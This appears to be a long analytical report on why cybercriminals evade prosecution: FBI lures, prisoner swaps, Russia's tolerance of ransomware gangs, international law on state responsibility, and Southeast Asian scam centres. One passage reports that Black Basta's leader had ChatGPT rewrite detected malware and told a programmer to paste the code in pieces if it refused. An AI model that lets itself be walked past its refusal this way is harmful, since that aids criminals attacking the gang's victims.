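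In the best-known case, from the early 2000s, two Russian hackers, Alexey Ivanov and Vasiliy Gorshkov, tried to extort money and jobs from American companies. The FBI had asked Russia for help in two related cases and received no answer, so it set up a fake computer security company in Seattle and invited the two men to an interview. Agents arrested them after they demonstrated their hacking skills. In another case, undercover agents caught Xiang Li by posing as business partners and arranging to meet him on Saipan, a Pacific island that he may not have realised was American territory.

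The United States has also lured people from friendly countries. It has an extradition treaty with Romania, but according to an American agent, Romania's chief prosecutor said she would extradite a Romanian when the United States extradited an American to Romania. Cezar Butu had helped steal payment card details from hundreds of American shops. The agent then posed online as a waitress and invited him to visit her, and Secret Service agents met him at the airport.

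Lures also help with evidence. A court that receives an extradition request wants proof that the suspect was the person using the computer. A Norwegian district court at first refused to extradite Mark Vartanyan to the United States after an expert testified that a virus had probably taken over his computer, although Norway did extradite him later. A suspect who comes to a meeting arranged under his online nickname will struggle to deny that the nickname is his, and he often brings his laptop, which can also be used as evidence.

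American courts will try defendants who were lured or kidnapped from abroad. In *Ker v. Illinois* (1886), the Supreme Court allowed the trial of a man whom an American agent had kidnapped in Peru, and later courts have made an exception only for torture and similar brutality. English courts are less tolerant. A barrister told D'Urso that a defendant lured to Britain would have a strong argument that the prosecution was an abuse of process.

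Whether lures break international law is still disputed. Critics say a lure violates the sovereignty of the suspect's country because police carry out part of the deception there without permission. Defenders reply that the deception targets one person and that no foreign officer enters the country. This fairly distinguishes a lure from a kidnapping, but police who run an operation by email can still bypass a government's right to decide who enforces the law on its territory.

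Other critics object that a lure deprives the suspect of the hearing that extradition would give him before he leaves home. Love needed such a hearing in Britain to raise the question of his health. The legal scholar Cherif Bassiouni argued that methods like these lead to arbitrary arrests, which human rights law forbids. Others answer that an indictment gives the arrest a legal basis, and that extradition treaties exist for the benefit of states and so give the suspect no right to the procedure.

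Lures may also make countries trust each other less and respond more slowly to ordinary requests. D'Urso would therefore reserve them for serious and continuing crimes committed for private gain, when no less intrusive method would work. The police should not entrap or threaten the suspect, and he must get a fair trial. These conditions are sensible, but the country that wants the suspect decides whether it has met them. It need not ask the other government first if that government has a record of refusing.

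The young man in Addis Ababa who used AI agents to break into 14 companies was also trying to improve his CV, so a fake job interview might well work on him. D'Urso's conditions would rule out this tactic for now, because there is no sign that Ethiopia would refuse to help.

### Prisoner exchanges

Even a convicted hacker may be sent home before finishing his sentence. On 1 August 2024, the United States returned Seleznev and another hacker, Vladislav Klyushin, to Russia in an exchange that freed the American journalist Evan Gershkovich, among others. Seleznev had served ten years of a 27-year sentence. Swiss police had arrested Klyushin in March 2021 for his part in a scheme that made tens of millions of dollars by trading on stolen company information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Extradited for Role in Hacking and Illegal Trading Scheme*. He had served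 less than three and a half years of a nine-year sentence.

The United States returned Vinnik to Russia in February 2025 in exchange for Marc Fogel, an American teacher. Vinnik had pleaded guilty in the United States but had not yet been sentenced. He had still spent more than seven years in custody in three countries, longer than many convicted fraudsters serve.

A possible exchange in October 2026 is much less clear. Russia freed Stephen Hubbard, a retired American teacher, soon after Montenegro released Mikhail Zvinchuk, a Russian war blogger whom the United States accuses of election interference. A former US ambassador and others suggested a link, but Russia and the United States deny it, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, U.S. Deny That American Hubbard Was Released in Exchange for Russian* (2026). Zvinchuk's case did not involve a cybercrime conviction.

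Prisoner exchanges bring home people who may have done nothing wrong, and few governments would refuse one to keep a hacker in prison. But exchanges also give Russia a reason to arrest more foreigners. Most hackers can't count on being exchanged, because their government chooses whom to ask for. Among those exchanged, Seleznev was the son of a member of the Russian parliament, and Klyushin's company had worked for the Russian government.

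### Trials at home

If a country won't extradite its citizen, it can put him on trial itself. American officials told D'Urso they were often happy with this. Michael DuBose, a former head of the Justice Department's computer crime section, said he gladly left cases to other countries unless he expected a sham. A foreign police force that had won one case was also more likely to help with the next.

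But a trial in the suspect's country needs evidence and witnesses from the victims' country. After May stopped McKinnon's extradition, British prosecutors had to decide whether to try him themselves. They declined because the reasons for holding the trial in the United States had not changed. May's decision was about where McKinnon could safely stand trial, but he was never tried anywhere. Love's lawyer had stressed that his client wanted to be tried in Britain, not to escape trial. The lower court in Love's case found that digital evidence could easily be sent to Britain from the United States, but that an informant might refuse to travel.

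The home country must also have an interest in the case. Butu and his partner, Iulian Dolan, had avoided Romanian victims, and D'Urso says Romania had no interest in prosecuting them, although he believes its treaty obliged it to. The American agent thought they would have received at most a year in prison there. In the United States, Dolan got seven years but Butu got only 21 months, so the choice of country may matter less for a minor gang member than American officials suggest. But a short sentence lets a gang's leader return to crime sooner.

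A suspect who is acquitted after a half-hearted prosecution in his own country, or given a suspended sentence, may be safer from extradition than he was before the trial. Under British extradition law, a prosecution at home for the same conduct can bar a later extradition, because the suspect would be tried twice for the same crime. Many countries have a similar rule.

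## Why does Russia shelter some cybercriminals, and does international law allow it?

Russia prosecutes some hackers. Lypko (2026), in *Arrest and Sentencing Disparities Across Russian-Speaking Threat Actors*, counts at least 2,490 convictions since 2014 under the parts of Russia's criminal code that deal specifically with computer crime. But most of the Russians whom Western governments publicly accuse of cybercrime remain free. The usual explanation is a bargain in which officials tolerate hackers who avoid Russian victims and make themselves useful. There is good evidence that such bargains exist, though much of it comes from criminals' own chats. It is less clear whether the Kremlin runs the system or many officials make separate deals.

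### What officials gain

A gang that is already inside foreign networks can collect information for a spy agency with little extra effort. Conti, a ransomware gang that fell apart in 2022, seems to have done this. In leaked chats, a member called Professor mentioned giving a list to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and said that his contacts in Russia's foreign intelligence service wanted material on COVID-19. Conti also supposedly targeted members of Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. In July 2020 it broke into Academi, an American military contractor, and the Russian government apparently received some of the files. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a study of these ties by the security company Recorded Future, describes the evidence that agencies assign work to gangs as anecdotal. It doesn't establish whether anyone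 ordered the Academi attack or the gang acted out of patriotism.

The Yahoo case is clearer because, according to Intel 471's *Black Basta exposed*, the FSB assigned criminals to break into Yahoo email accounts in 2014.

The state can also use criminals as extra hackers and deny involvement in their work. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, sorts such people by how close they are to the government. Some take jobs from an intelligence agency, while others only rent servers to anyone who pays. Ransomware gangs fall in between. They work for profit and officials tolerate them, but they may also take on political jobs.

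Some officials may protect cybercriminals for money. DataBreaches' *Black Basta exposed* (2025) reports that in November 2022 a ransomware boss known as Tramp told a partner that he had people in the FSB and the GRU and had "been feeding them for a long time". This may refer to bribes, but Computer Weekly's *On the murky trail of one of the leaders of Black Basta* translates the verb as "supplied", which could also mean supplying information. An anonymous source gave the messages to journalists. A Russian prosecution provides firmer evidence. In January 2025 the government seized $10 million in bitcoin from a former member of the Investigative Committee, a federal investigating agency, in a bribery case linked to the leaders of a criminal forum called Infraud. So some officials do take money from cybercriminals, but the state sometimes punishes them for it.

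### The rule about victims

Russian-speaking criminals have long avoided victims in Russia and the other members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Some malware checks a computer's keyboard layout to avoid victims in these countries, and criminal forums ban members who attack them. Since May 2024, Recorded Future has also seen ransomware operators forbid attacks on the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. This wider ban can't be very effective, since Recorded Future also found that India had more victims listed on ransomware gangs' websites in 2024 than any other Asian country. Some of the gangs responsible may have no ties to Russia.

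A March 2024 chat in Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* suggests how officials police these limits. A negotiator called Tinker warned GG, the leader of the ransomware gang Black Basta, that the FSB was looking for him because of an attack on a "friendly" country. GG answered that his people sometimes probed Chinese networks but never locked anything there. He also asked which of three security agencies was after him, and seems to have expected questions rather than a raid.

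In February 2025, someone leaked about 200,000 of Black Basta's messages and accused the gang of crossing a line by attacking Russian banks. Trellix found no sign of such attacks in the messages, so the leaker may have had another motive, but he evidently expected readers to believe this one.

### "Controlled impunity"

Recorded Future argues that since 2023 Russia has moved from tolerating cybercriminals to managing them. According to its study, officials protect gangs useful to the state and sacrifice others when foreign pressure rises. The study covers May 2024 to September 2025, after police from several countries began Operation Endgame, a campaign against ransomware gangs and their suppliers.

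Recorded Future's best example is Sergey Ivanov, who ran three money-laundering services, including the cryptocurrency exchange Cryptex. The United States alleges that they handled more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds. In September 2024, American and European authorities seized servers and cryptocurrency from the services. About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee announced that it had arrested nearly 100 people and seized rubles worth $16 million. Recorded Future infers that Russian investigators had been watching Ivanov for some time, because such a large operation would take more than a week to prepare. If so, they knew about him and waited to act until foreign governments had made the case embarrassing for Russia.

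Vitaly Kovalev has had a very different experience. German police say he led Conti, which grew out of an older gang called Trickbot. In May 2025 they announced that he and three other alleged Trickbot members were on the EU's most-wanted list. By that October, Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of the four. In the Black Basta chats, a programmer says that a Trickbot leader called Bentley had links to the FSB. Recorded Future identifies Bentley as Kovalev, but it also lists the name as an alias of Maksim Galochkin, another of the four. The remark is therefore weaker evidence that Kovalev had FSB links than Recorded Future suggests.

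Other cases fit the theory less well. Russian media reported the arrest of Fyodor Andreev, another alleged Trickbot member, in July 2024, two months after Germany named him. That November, police arrested Mikhail Matveev, a ransomware attacker for whom the FBI had offered $10 million. A Kaliningrad court convicted him the next month but sentenced him to only 18 months of restricted freedom, which means supervision outside prison.

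In April 2025, police arrested two executives of Aeza, a company that rented servers to criminals, on allegations that it hosted a Russian drug market. Aeza had also hosted part of a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign, but its usefulness to the state did not prevent the arrests.

Recorded Future's theory is hard to test because it fits every outcome. The company interprets a real prosecution as a sacrifice, a brief detention as a show and the absence of any arrest as protection, though it treats these events as indicators, not proof. It also forecast that Russia would mostly arrest money launderers and politically awkward hosting companies over the following six to twelve months, so the arrests since October 2025 would test the theory better than the cases it was based on.

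The same pattern could arise without anyone managing it. Some Conti members thought the intelligence services were neutral or friendly towards ransomware gangs, while the ordinary police were on the Americans' side. If each agency protects its own informants and sources of income, gangs with friends in the FSB will survive while money launderers without them go to jail. Recorded Future concedes that bribery and rivalry between agencies complicate its account.

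If the Kremlin decides whom to protect, it makes sense for a foreign government trying to get someone arrested to put pressure on the Kremlin. If a mid-ranking officer decides, the result may depend more on which agency receives the file.

### The REvil arrests

Russia and the United States began to cooperate a little on ransomware cases after a 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. In January 2022 Russian authorities raided members of REvil, another ransomware gang. The raids seemed to be the start of wider cooperation, but Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

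Lypko counts 27 cases in which Russia appeared to cooperate with Western governments, 18 of them in early 2022, and concludes that Moscow was using arrests as diplomatic leverage before the invasion. The timing is consistent with that, but also with a more sincere effort that the war cut short, since 18 cases in a few weeks don't show what Russia would have done in peacetime.

In June 2025 a Russian court convicted four REvil members of trafficking in payment card data, but not of extortion, and sentenced them to the time they had already served. Recorded Future cites the gang's sentences as a sign that criminals who spare Russia and its neighbours can expect limited punishment. In one place it calls them suspended sentences, which is misleading if the four had been in custody since the raids. In that case they spent nearly three and a half years locked up, not far below the median American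 sentence of about four years in Lypko's data. We can't infer from their case how courts treated the others arrested in the raids.

The narrow charge is more suspicious than the length of the sentences, but it may have an innocent explanation. To prove extortion, Russian prosecutors would have needed evidence from victims abroad. If American help stopped after the invasion, the prosecutors may have charged the men with what they could prove from the seized computers.

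Other gangs treated arrests like these as a real threat. After one REvil-related arrest in November 2023, members of Black Basta wiped the cryptocurrency wallets and other data they had shared with the arrested man.

### Oleg Nefedov's release in Armenia

On 21 June 2024, police in Yerevan, Armenia, arrested Oleg Nefedov, a Russian who is the alleged leader of Black Basta. The United States wanted him, and the court had 72 hours to decide whether to keep him in custody, but he had left before it ruled.

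Accounts of how Nefedov left differ. Intel 471, relying on the Armenian news outlet 168.am, reports that the time limit expired at 4 p.m. on 24 June, that his lawyer then asked for a 15-minute adjournment, and that Nefedov walked out. In that case, the police may have had no legal power to stop him. Cyber Daily's *Black Basta ransomware leader slips away from courtroom* (2025) instead reports that he went out for a walk and drove away in front of police and court officials, and that the judge then ordered his arrest. Armenian media later reported that the judge had been disciplined for holding the hearing too late.

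GG stopped posting in the gang's chats on the day of the arrest and returned on 3 July. He told a colleague that he had called a powerful friend and asked for a "green corridor", and that Russian officials had flown in to get him out. He also claimed that someone he called "number one" had known about it. The colleague used Putin's initials to ask whether he meant the president, but GG neither confirmed nor denied it.

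The dates are good evidence that GG is Nefedov, but they reveal little about who freed him. A gang leader whose staff fear arrest has an obvious reason to boast of powerful friends, and a missed court deadline could have freed him without any help from Moscow. Someone may also have arranged for the court to miss it. Disciplinary action against the judge doesn't settle the question, since incompetence, a bribe or political pressure could have caused the delay.

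The gang's ordinary life in Moscow is better evidence of tolerance than GG's story. Trellix found that it apparently had two offices there, with drivers, entrance passes and a weekly canteen menu, and spent about $2,000 a week on food. At New Year the staff discussed going to a two-Michelin-star restaurant. They worried about being caught, mainly by foreign police, but their way of life doesn't suggest they were hiding from the local police.

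They also used ChatGPT to write fraudulent letters in English, debug code and automate collecting victims' contact details. When security software began to detect some of their tools, GG told a programmer to have ChatGPT rewrite them in another programming language, and to paste the code in pieces if it refused. GG bought the accounts from an online marketplace.

In January 2026, German prosecutors and federal police publicly named Nefedov as the suspected founder and ringleader of Black Basta. *Former Conti member, now known as "Devman," added to Interpol's wanted list* (Dissent, 2026) reproduces their appeal for help. According to Bitdefender, the German authorities suspect him of extorting more than 100 companies in Germany alone. *Ukraine–Germany operation targets Black Basta, Russian leader wanted* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Ukrainian and German police raided homes in Ukraine as part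 of the same investigation and identified two Ukrainian suspects. In July 2026, Lypko wrote that Nefedov still seemed to be free in Russia.

### Who gets caught

Lypko, an analyst at the security company Flare, compared three sets of records to try to look beyond individual stories. The first contains convictions for computer crime in Russia and Ukraine from 2014 to 2025. The second contains 387 Western indictments and sanctions from 2000 to 2026, and the third lists publicised arrests in the former Soviet Union over the same period. Together they cover about 700 people in 300 cases. Lypko looked for patterns that appear in more than one set rather than adding up the records, because each set counts different things.

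The clearest pattern concerns nationality. For each of five countries, the table shows how many nationals Western governments had named and how many of them the police had arrested.

| Nationality | Named | Arrested | Arrested in their own country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 266 | 83 | 11 |
| Ukrainian | 49 | 34 | 7 |
| Estonian | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Moldovan | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Latvian | 7 | 6 | 2 |

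Most of the 11 arrests of Russians at home were for something else, such as treason or an unrelated fraud. Lypko sees the difference between Russians and Ukrainians as a sign that the two governments now treat hackers differently. Ukraine has certainly changed. In July 2025, for example, its security service and French police arrested the alleged administrator of XSS, a large criminal forum, who could probably have been identified years earlier.

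But the table doesn't support this explanation very well, because police caught only seven of the 49 Ukrainians in Ukraine. Even without those arrests, more than half of the Ukrainians would still have been caught, compared with less than a third of the Russians. Ukrainians may travel more, or live in countries that arrest people at the US government's request. Russian policy could still matter indirectly, since a hacker who feels safe at home has less reason to leave.

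The Russian total also includes people whom Western governments had only sanctioned. Lypko finds that these governments often sanction people who never leave a safe country, so including them lowers the Russian arrest rate. Secret indictments also distort the rate, because prosecutors may wait to publish an indictment until they have given up hope of an arrest, which leaves too many fugitives in the public record.

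The location of the victims is better evidence of a Russian policy. About 70% of the publicised arrests in Russia involved Russian victims, while about 80% of those in Ukraine and the other former Soviet republics involved foreign victims. Lypko considers this the strongest evidence in the data but not proof, because the figures cover only arrests that reached the press. Police who work with the FBI have a strong reason to announce cases with American victims, and Russian police have had little reason to do so since 2022.

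The median Russian sentence was about 6.8 years, compared with roughly four in the United States. But Russia reserves its heaviest sentences for acts it regards as attacks on the state or on domestic order, so the median is a poor guide to what a hacker who robs foreigners can expect.

All three sets of records are incomplete. The conviction figures leave out cybercrime that prosecutors charged as ordinary fraud, and the Western record leans towards American cases. The counts also vary, with 34 arrested Ukrainians in one place and 36 in another, but such small differences wouldn't change the main result. Flare sells security services and uses the findings to promote a longer report.

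Russia denies responsibility for the attacks. It could point to its thousands of convictions and argue that courts cannot convict people on evidence they never receive. It could also fairly complain that American agents lure its citizens abroad instead of working with its police. Those arguments would be more convincing if Russia regularly prosecuted people like Kovalev when foreign governments named them.

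### When a private hacker's act counts as the state's

Even if every boast in the chats is true, Russia is not automatically responsible under international law for what Black Basta did. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Many of them reflect customary law, which binds all states, though the Articles themselves are not a treaty.

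A state is responsible for its own organs, so an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, who hacks a power company acts for Russia even if he uses a false identity online. Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility extends this to private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interpreted control narrowly in Nicaragua's case against the United States in 1986. The United States had paid and equipped the contra rebels, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because the US had not had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control", but for organised groups in an armed conflict.

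If an FSB officer tells a Conti member to steal emails from Bellingcat, the theft counts as Russia's act because the hacker followed an instruction. If the hacker locks a hospital's computers the next day to make money, that attack doesn't count as Russia's act, even if the officer knows about it and takes a share. Merely suggesting targets or giving financial support wouldn't make an attack Russia's act either. Hakmeh and colleagues think that attacks by LockBit, a large ransomware gang based in Russia, probably wouldn't count as Russia's acts.

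A state can also become responsible for an act after it happens by adopting it as its own. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said it was theoretically possible that patriotic Russian hackers had interfered in American elections. That falls well short of adoption, which would require him to embrace their actions as part of a Russian state effort.

The law on control dates from a time when armed groups generally needed a government to supply their weapons. Hackers can buy what they need cheaply, so some lawyers want a lower threshold. AI strengthens their argument, since the amateur in Addis Ababa broke into 14 companies with ordinary commercial coding agents. But a lower threshold could make Ukraine responsible for the volunteers it has encouraged to hack Russian targets. States that benefit from the present rules would have little reason to agree to new ones, and Hakmeh and colleagues expect any change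 to take years.

To make a legal claim, the victim state must prove who controlled the hacker and show that the attack broke an obligation, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. Governments have publicly blamed Russia for many cyberattacks, but according to Hakmeh and colleagues, none has explicitly called one of these attacks a breach of international law. Some lack evidence they can reveal, or fear retaliation. Others prefer vague rules because they run their own cyber operations.

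### The duty not to harbour attackers

A victim state can make a weaker claim that does not require proof of control. The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 arose after British warships hit mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and had given no warning. The court said a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other states, a duty lawyers call due diligence.

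In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on a similar norm for computers. If a state knows that someone is using its territory to break international law through computers, it should not let this go on, and it should try to stop private hackers from using its territory in the same way. This norm is voluntary, so breaking it isn't in itself illegal.

Governments disagree about whether there is also a binding duty. Most states that have published a position say there is, as do the European Union and the African Union in their common positions. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept that it is part of customary law. The United States and the United Kingdom are among the most vocal critics of Russia's tolerance of ransomware gangs, but on their own view of the law, that tolerance breaks no general duty. They may be reluctant to accept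 the duty partly out of self-interest, since criminals also rent servers in both countries.

Where the duty exists, it requires only reasonable effort. A country with two trained investigators doesn't break it by failing to find a hacker whom nobody has reported. Lawyers still disagree about whether a government must know of the crime or only should have known, and about whether it must prevent attacks or only act against those it learns about.

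Nefedov's case would avoid most of these problems. Germany has named him publicly and circulated a wanted notice through Interpol, so Russia can hardly claim ignorance. The Cryptex arrests make it hard for Russia to argue that its police are too weak. Russia's constitution prevents it from extraditing him, but it could still investigate him at home. Germany would have a strong argument if the EU's view of the law is right. It would have to show that Russia had made no serious effort, though, and a secret investigation would be hard to rule out.

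### What a victim state may do

Any state may respond with unfriendly but lawful measures, known as retorsion, without proving a legal breach. In 2022, for example, Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran over a cyberattack.

Countermeasures go further and would normally be illegal, but a state may use them to make another state stop breaking international law and repair the damage. For instance, it could freeze the other government's assets or disable servers in that country. Countermeasures must be proportionate and may not involve force. The United States, Britain, Japan and several European countries accept that this rule applies to cyberattacks, while China, Brazil and Cuba are more cautious.

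A state may take countermeasures only in response to another state's breach of international law, so a gang's attack alone does not justify them. The victim state must show either that the other state was behind the attack or that it failed in a binding duty to stop it. France and Switzerland have explicitly said that a breach of this duty, known as due diligence, can justify countermeasures. A government that rejects the duty, as the United States does, cannot use the second argument.

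Even among those who accept that a victim state may take countermeasures against Russia, the choice of target is unsettled. Disabling a gang's servers in Russia would help the victims more than freezing Russian state property, but countermeasures are meant to pressure a state. Some scholars argue that a victim state may act directly against the hackers when the hackers' own government won't.

In an emergency, a state can plead necessity without proving that another state did anything wrong. It must face a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest and have no other way to protect that interest. Its response must also not seriously harm another state's essential interests. An attack that shut down a country's hospitals might qualify, but one that stopped production at a chemical company almost certainly would not.

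International institutions offer little help. Russia can veto any resolution in the UN Security Council, and the International Court of Justice can generally hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction. No state has yet brought a case to the court over a cyberattack.

Hakmeh and colleagues would focus more on states that harbour attackers, whether or not anyone can prove that officials ordered the attacks. One of their models is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that publicly lists countries with weak controls on financial crime. A similar list for cybercrime wouldn't require proof that the FSB directed a particular gang. But its compilers would have to distinguish governments that refuse to arrest hackers from those that are unable to, or poor countries with overworked police could be listed alongside Russia.

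## How do the scam centres of Southeast Asia escape prosecution?

The bosses of Southeast Asia's scam centres escape prosecution because of who controls the land and who shares the profits. The centres are much easier to find than Russian ransomware gangs, which are hard to prosecute partly because their members hide behind nicknames. Some centres hold thousands of workers behind high walls topped with barbed wire. The UN Human Rights Office report *A Wicked Problem* (2026) cites satellite images and reports from the ground that place 74% of scam compounds in the Mekong region, which includes Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar.

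### From job advert to cryptocurrency

Recruiters advertise well-paid jobs abroad, and many applicants discover the real work only after guards have locked them in. Some centres then sell workers to one another. OHCHR cites an estimate of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries and says that recruiters deceived most of them about the work or the conditions. Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that other scammers take the job willingly, but nobody knows how many. OHCHR interviewed 19 survivors and drew on the accounts of about 45 others, and people who chose the work are unlikely to be among them.

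Scammers call one common fraud pig butchering, comparing the victim to a pig fattened before slaughter. A worker starts a conversation on social media or a dating service, wins the person's trust over days or weeks, and then recommends an investment in cryptocurrency. The victim pays through a website that imitates a real trading platform and shows false profits. By the time the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers have moved it.

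The stolen money usually goes first to mule accounts, which belong to people who let criminals use them. Launderers convert it into cryptocurrency and move it through several digital wallets. Brokers who trade privately rather than on an exchange then convert it back into ordinary money that the criminals can bank.

UNODC estimates that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025, according to *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026). Tabla reports that losses have at least tripled since 2023. Some of the increase may come from wider coverage, since the 2023 estimate of $18 billion to $37 billion (UNODC, 2024) covered only East and Southeast Asia. Neither range includes American victims, who lost $10 billion in 2024 to scams based in Southeast Asia, according to UN News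 (2026).

### What AI adds

AI can help scam workers at each stage of the conversation. A language model can translate a worker's messages and suggest the next reply, as the smaller model did for staff at the Chinese dating-app studio. Face-swapping software lets a worker appear on a video call as the person in the profile photos, and voice cloning lets the worker sound like that person on a phone call.

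UNODC has documented criminals in the region using generative AI, deepfakes and automated fraud, but it is hard to say how much of their income depends on these tools. JURIST's *UNODC report reveals Asian crime syndicates exploit advanced tech* (2024) reports a 600% rise in deepfake-related content connected to crime in Southeast Asia in the first half of 2024. That percentage means little without the starting number, and it measures content rather than victims.

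The centres' recruitment suggests they still need people. Koroleva reports that adverts linked to the industry have sought speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and several other European languages. The centres would have no reason to seek these speakers if they could leave every conversation to a translation model. The industry also grew large before language models could hold a long conversation. American prosecutors say one group's compounds date from about 2015 and used thousands of telephones and millions of phone numbers. Their announcement doesn't mention AI.

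So far, AI seems mostly to make existing workers more productive. If it begins to replace them, criminals will have less reason to traffic people, but scam centres will also no longer need the walls and dormitories that help police identify them. OHCHR already reports scam operations in single apartments, gated houses and hotels. A few managers running AI personas from a flat would be about as hard to find as a ransomware gang.

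### Militias, tycoons and moving vans

Armed groups hold much of the land on Myanmar's border with Thailand, so the national police can't simply go in and search a scam compound. Russia, by contrast, could arrest most of the hackers it shelters. In May 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on one of these armed groups, the Karen National Army, and its leader, Saw Chit Thu. That September it also sanctioned nine people who operated under the group's protection in the border town of Shwe Kokko. If another country asked Myanmar's government to extradite any of them, its officials may have no means of making the arrest.

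Cambodia's government controls its territory, but powerful Cambodians profit from the scam industry. The *New York Times* article *Why Cambodia Handed Over a Man Accused of Stealing Billions* (2026) cites experts who call the industry a pillar of the economy. In September 2024 the United States sanctioned the Cambodian businessman Ly Yong Phat over scam compounds. Ordinary officials also profit. The United Nations' *UN report details grave abuses against those trafficked into scam centres* (2026) cites survivors from several countries who described border officials helping recruiters, and police who threatened survivors and extorted money from them.

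Cambodia's leaders have more to lose from serious enforcement than Russia's do. Closing every centre would hurt landlords, banks and some of the government's own supporters, while a Russian official who gives up a hacker loses a source of bribes or information.

Centres also survive by moving. OHCHR reports that many reopen or relocate soon after a raid and quickly replace their workers, which is why some observers call the raids "performative". *Asian scam operations worth €35 billion spreading across the world, UN warns* (Blackburn, 2025) reports that by April 2025 syndicates were expanding into other parts of the world in response to crackdowns. Starting again is fairly easy because the same criminal networks sell trafficking, money laundering and stolen data as services. UNODC's Delphine Schantz compares the arrangement to corporate franchising.

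The scam centres' financial services can move as well. Huione Pay, a Cambodian payment company that American officials accuse of laundering money for scammers, began taking down its signs in May 2025. By November, a company called H-Pay had replaced it, according to US Treasury findings summarised in *美国制裁太子集团陈志背后大哥 揭露诈骗网络* (2026).

### The case against Chen Zhi

Chen Zhi, an alleged cyber scam kingpin, rose to prominence in Cambodia and was protected there until he was arrested and extradited to China. He had left China, become a Cambodian citizen in 2014 and founded Prince Group, a conglomerate with businesses in property, banking and tourism. He also advised the prime minister, and in 2020 the king gave him the title "Neak Oknha", an honour that requires a $500,000 donation to the government, according to The Record's *Alleged cyber scam kingpin arrested, extradited to China*.

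In October 2025 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging Chen Zhi, the chairman of Prince Group, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. The US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* describes hundreds of trafficked workers in compounds across Cambodia, many under threat of violence. Prosecutors say that Chen kept photographs of beatings and ledgers showing which fraud ran in which room. He allegedly once told subordinates to beat workers who caused trouble, but not to death.

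The indictment also accuses his circle of bribing officials in several countries. One unnamed associate allegedly bought a yacht worth more than $3 million for a senior foreign official, according to China Qiaowang's *太子集团又一“幕后大佬”找到了？* (2026). Prince Group denies all of this.

AP's *Cambodia extradites alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi to China* (2026) reports that Prince boasted of making $30 million a day from scams. That would be almost $11 billion a year, more than Americans lost to all the region's scams in 2024. The figure is possible because the group had victims in many countries, but Prince may have been describing its best days or exaggerating.

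On the day they unsealed the indictment, prosecutors asked a court to confiscate 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. It was the largest forfeiture action in the Justice Department's history. Chen had held the private keys, the secret codes needed to spend the coins, but the bitcoin was already in American custody. The department did not explain in its announcement how the government got it. The claim was a civil one against the property itself, so prosecutors could pursue it without first arresting Chen.

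Cambodia first responded that it hoped the Americans and the British, who had also imposed sanctions, had "sufficient proof". In December 2025 a royal decree revoked Chen's Cambodian citizenship. Cambodian police arrested him and two other Chinese citizens on 6 January 2026 and sent them to China, the same day according to AP and on 7 January according to Chinese state television.

The case in China has moved slowly. Chinese authorities approved Chen's formal arrest on 6 July, according to the Chinese magazine Caixin's *押解回国半年后 跨境赌诈犯罪集团头目陈志被批捕* (2026), which lists fraud, running casinos, intentional injury, illegal business activity and copyright infringement among the suspected offences. Zhang (2026) explains in *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* that the injury allegation could lead to the death penalty. Zhang calls the allegations charges, but in China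 formal arrest comes before an indictment, and by late October there was no public report of a trial. Caixin does not list human trafficking among the offences, although it is central to the American account.

American authorities have the bitcoin and Chinese authorities have Chen, so victims may have to seek compensation from two governments. Provisional liquidators appointed by a court in the British Virgin Islands list 30 offshore companies linked to him. They told Caixin that Chinese victims might be able to claim if the companies go into liquidation and have enough money (*独家｜太子集团联合临时清算人：中国受害者或可申报债权*, 2026).

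### Why China got him

Cambodia's decision to send Chen to China has a legal explanation. Cambodia signed an extradition treaty with China in 1999 but has none with the United States. After the royal decree, no one could accuse Cambodia of surrendering its own citizen. China, which does not recognise dual nationality, stressed that Chen was Chinese.

But the law didn't require Cambodia to act as it did. Once Chen was a foreigner, Cambodia could have expelled him to the United States, as the Maldives did with Roman Seleznev. It isn't clear whether the United States made a formal request, and it may not have done so if it expected a refusal.

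China had much more influence over Cambodia. It is Cambodia's largest foreign investor and main arms supplier, and it pays for much of the country's infrastructure. It also had its own reasons to pursue Chen. The Beijing police set up a task force in May 2020 to investigate Prince Group, and Chinese courts heard at least 13 criminal cases involving the group over the next five years, but Chen himself remained free.

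Jason Tower, an expert on organised crime quoted by the *New York Times*, thinks China's main concern was to keep Chen out of American custody. The indictment alleges that Prince Group executives boasted of connections with Chinese officials, and that in May 2023 an official in the Ministry of Public Security promised to get the group's associates "off the hook". Jacob Sims, a visiting fellow at Harvard quoted by The Record, says Cambodia's elite also avoids having its dealings aired in an American court.

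The timing supports Tower's explanation. China investigated Chen for more than five years without gaining custody of him, then gained it less than three months after the American indictment became public. But the indictment also made Chen an embarrassment to Cambodia, which might finally have agreed to an older Chinese request. Cambodia says its police and China's had worked on the case for months, which fits either explanation.

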